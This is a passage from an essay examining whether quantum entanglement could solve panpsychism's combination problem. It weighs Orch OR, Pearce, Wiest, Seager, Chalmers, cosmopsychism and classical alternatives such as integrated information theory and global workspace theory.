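His other reply is that collapse sets the boundary. In Orch OR, a subject exists at the moment a superposition collapses, and it extends as far as the collapse does. This gives a definite answer, but Penrose's formula includes all the mass that the superposition displaces. If the surrounding water has become entangled, its mass is included too, and the collapse would take in the water as well as the microtubules. So the boundary falls in the right place only if the tubulins have stayed isolated, which Orch OR requires and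 its critics think is impossible.

Someone who doubts collapse could restrict the claim to coherent subsystems, meaning groups whose members are strongly entangled with one another and hardly at all with anything else. This has some physical support, since two spins in a perfect singlet cannot be entangled with a third system. But the brain's clearest examples of such groups are the pairs of electrons in its chemical bonds. The rule would therefore produce an enormous number of subjects about the size of a bond, leaving roughly the original problem of how small experiences combine into one.

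David Pearce, by contrast, accepts that decoherence is fast. According to BLTC Research, which publishes his work, binding depends on superpositions of neurons that last less than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). To its credit, the proposal includes a test, which is to look for these superpositions in cultured neurons by interferometry. However, light travels only 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, so distant neurons could not form a new entangled state before the old one had decohered.

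### Half a subject

Entanglement comes in degrees. The usual measure is entropy, which runs from 0 for no entanglement to 1 for a singlet. It is 0.47 for the state √0.9 |↑↓⟩ − √0.1 |↓↑⟩, and 0.08 if the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 instead. Whether two experiences belong to the same person doesn't seem to be a matter of degree. People can be drowsy or confused, but it is hard to make sense of two experiences being 8% of the way to belonging to one person.

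A defender can say that this is a failure of imagination and that unity also fades by degrees. After surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, patients sometimes behave as if they had two centres of awareness, and philosophers disagree about how many subjects each patient has. Wiest says that a quantum theory could predict when subjects split and fuse in such cases, but any theory on which unity depends on communication within the brain could do the same, because the operation cuts the fibres that carry it.

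Unless any amount of entanglement can join experiences, there must be a threshold. Collapse provides one, because it either happens or does not. A threshold on the amount of entanglement would be arbitrary unless something else in physics changed at the same point.

### The shape of an experience

Chalmers thinks the most serious worry is that the structure of an entangled state is quite unlike the structure of experience. A visual field is a continuous spread of coloured regions, some nearer to each other than others, whereas the state of 100 qubits is a list of about 10³⁰ numbers, one for each possible pattern of zeros and ones.

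The mismatch between experience and brain activity was a problem before the quantum proposals. Michael Lockwood, in *The Grain Problem* (1993), asks how a flawless note on a violin could be identical with a messy sequence of electrical changes in billions of neurons. The dots in a newspaper photograph merge into smooth greys when a viewer stands far enough away, but a mind cannot stand back from its own brain. Simply giving each particle a trace of colour doesn't solve the problem either, because the same particles may later take part in hearing or smelling.

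Lockwood looked to quantum mechanics for an answer, but to a feature other than entanglement. Physicists can describe a quantum system using many different sets of measurable quantities, and the theory does not single out one set, such as the positions of the particles, as the real one. A coarse, smooth feature of the brain may therefore be as basic as the arrangement of its atoms, and consciousness may be the brain's state in terms of one such set. This leaves open what picks out that set. Lockwood did not reach this idea through panpsychism, which he found "preposterous" according to BLTC Research's *Naturalistic Panpsychism?* (1996), a review of his earlier book.

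Gambini and Pullin argue in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* that the shortage of basic qualities is an illusion left over from classical physics, because entangled systems have exponentially many new states and properties. They are right about the numbers, but having enough states does not establish which one is the smell of coffee. Large numbers of states also do not require entanglement, since ten ordinary switches have 1,024 settings.

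Wiest answers that calcium carries the detailed pattern of neural firing into the microtubules, so that their collective state mirrors what the neurons represent. On this account, the layout of a visual field comes from the neurons, as it does in ordinary neuroscience, and the entangled state only has to unify it. Ma and Wang similarly grant that Wiest's principle helps explain unity and causal power, but say it leaves the particular character of experiences largely unexplained.

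### From one state to one subject

Even if all of these problems were solved and a brain did hold one isolated entangled state, it would not follow from physics that there was one subject. James would ask why the state should have a feeling of its own. The two electrons of a helium atom form a singlet, which is an entangled state, but most people do not conclude that the atom has a point of view. Getting from one state to one subject requires the further premise that experience belongs to whatever has a basic physical state, and the argument depends mostly on this premise.

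Given that premise, entanglement replaces small experiences with a new one instead of combining them. Seager calls this process combinatorial infusion. When the parts merge, their separate experiences cease to exist, much as a classical black hole keeps only the mass, charge and spin of whatever fell in. This avoids James's objection, because the hundred original feelings no longer exist alongside the hundred-and-first. Chalmers classes the view as one on which a person is a basic physical thing that happens to be large.

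Joining experiences this way also changes what panpsychism explains. The tiny experiences that were supposed to make up a human experience no longer exist once it does. Seager answers that they determine the new experience by an intelligible rule, as the states of the parts and their interactions determine an entangled state. Nobody has stated the rule for experiences.

### Starting with the universe

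If entanglement spreads to everything, one option is to accept cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is conscious and that its experience is more basic than ours. Quantum mechanics gives this view some support, because on interpretations without collapse the universe may be the only thing with a complete state of its own.

Cosmopsychists then have the reverse problem of explaining how one mind yields many, which Chalmers calls the decomposition problem and thinks is as hard as the original. If each of us is the universal mind, we are all the same person and should have the same experiences. If we are fragments of it, cosmopsychists have to explain why you don't feel my headache even though the universal mind has both our experiences. Decoherence doesn't explain this, because it divides the universe's state into branches that no longer interfere, and two people talking in a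 room are in the same branch.

In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness*, Philip Goff proposes a hybrid view in which a basic law of nature produces new subjects, while the qualities they experience derive from qualities that already existed. This view does not explain subjects in terms of anything simpler. Whether the law applies to brains because of their entanglement or because of how they process information is a separate question.

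Another option is to accept that nearly every composite thing is conscious in a very thin sense, as The Brains Blog's *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* (2019) does. You and your chair would then together form a subject, though not an interesting one. When people ask what is conscious, they usually mean what has an interesting kind of consciousness, the kind that goes with planning, introspection and speech. On this view, ordinary brain function distinguishes the interesting subjects from the rest, so entanglement isn't needed to do so.

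### Two independent questions

Whether panpsychism is true and whether the brain contains a large entangled state are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are coherent.

| | Large entangled state in the brain | No such state |
|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism or panprotopsychism true | Wiest's view | small experiences combine in some other way |
| Both false | a new brain mechanism, as in Fisher's proposal | the standard view in neuroscience |

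Seager himself allows that experiences could merge when nothing physical does. He sees little evidence that anything in the brain merges physically as entangled particles do, and says that mental merging could accompany something as ordinary as widespread synchrony between neurons. Chalmers worries that if only the experiences merge, the merged experience may have no effects. The view is still consistent, and a measurement that ruled out entanglement in the brain would not refute it.

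If an experiment confirmed long-lived entanglement between neurons, that would not make panpsychism more likely unless classical explanations of the unity of consciousness had failed.

### Unity without quantum states

Several accounts of unity need no quantum states. Goff has proposed "phenomenal bonding", a relation between subjects that makes their experiences parts of one experience. Physics might already describe this relation from the outside, as distance or causation. Chalmers calls the approach promising but thinks it faces the boundary problem again, since everything in the universe stands in some spatial or causal relation to everything else. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* argues that the proposal does not answer James's objection.

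*Panqualityism*, which *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* defends, does without small subjects. It holds that the world's basic ingredients are qualities such as redness, which nobody is aware of until a brain uses them in the right way. The view still needs a theory of awareness to explain what combining small subjects was meant to explain. One version explains awareness by its function in the brain, but Chalmers objects that this brings back the hard problem.

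Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory scores a system's consciousness by how strongly its parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Its boundary rule counts a system as conscious only if it neither contains nor belongs to a system with a higher score. Ordinary neurons with feedback loops can score highly. Mørch (2018), in *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, argues that the theory would help with the combination problem if panpsychists could adopt it. The drawback of the boundary rule is that whether a piece of brain is conscious depends on what it is connected to, even if nothing inside it changes.

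Most neuroscientists try to explain the unity of experience by how the brain functions. In global workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to memory, speech and planning at once. The redness and shape of a cup belong together because the same systems can use both to name the cup or pick it up. Chalmers's objection to Crick and Koch also applies to this account, and to entanglement unless one assumes that entangled states have experiences.
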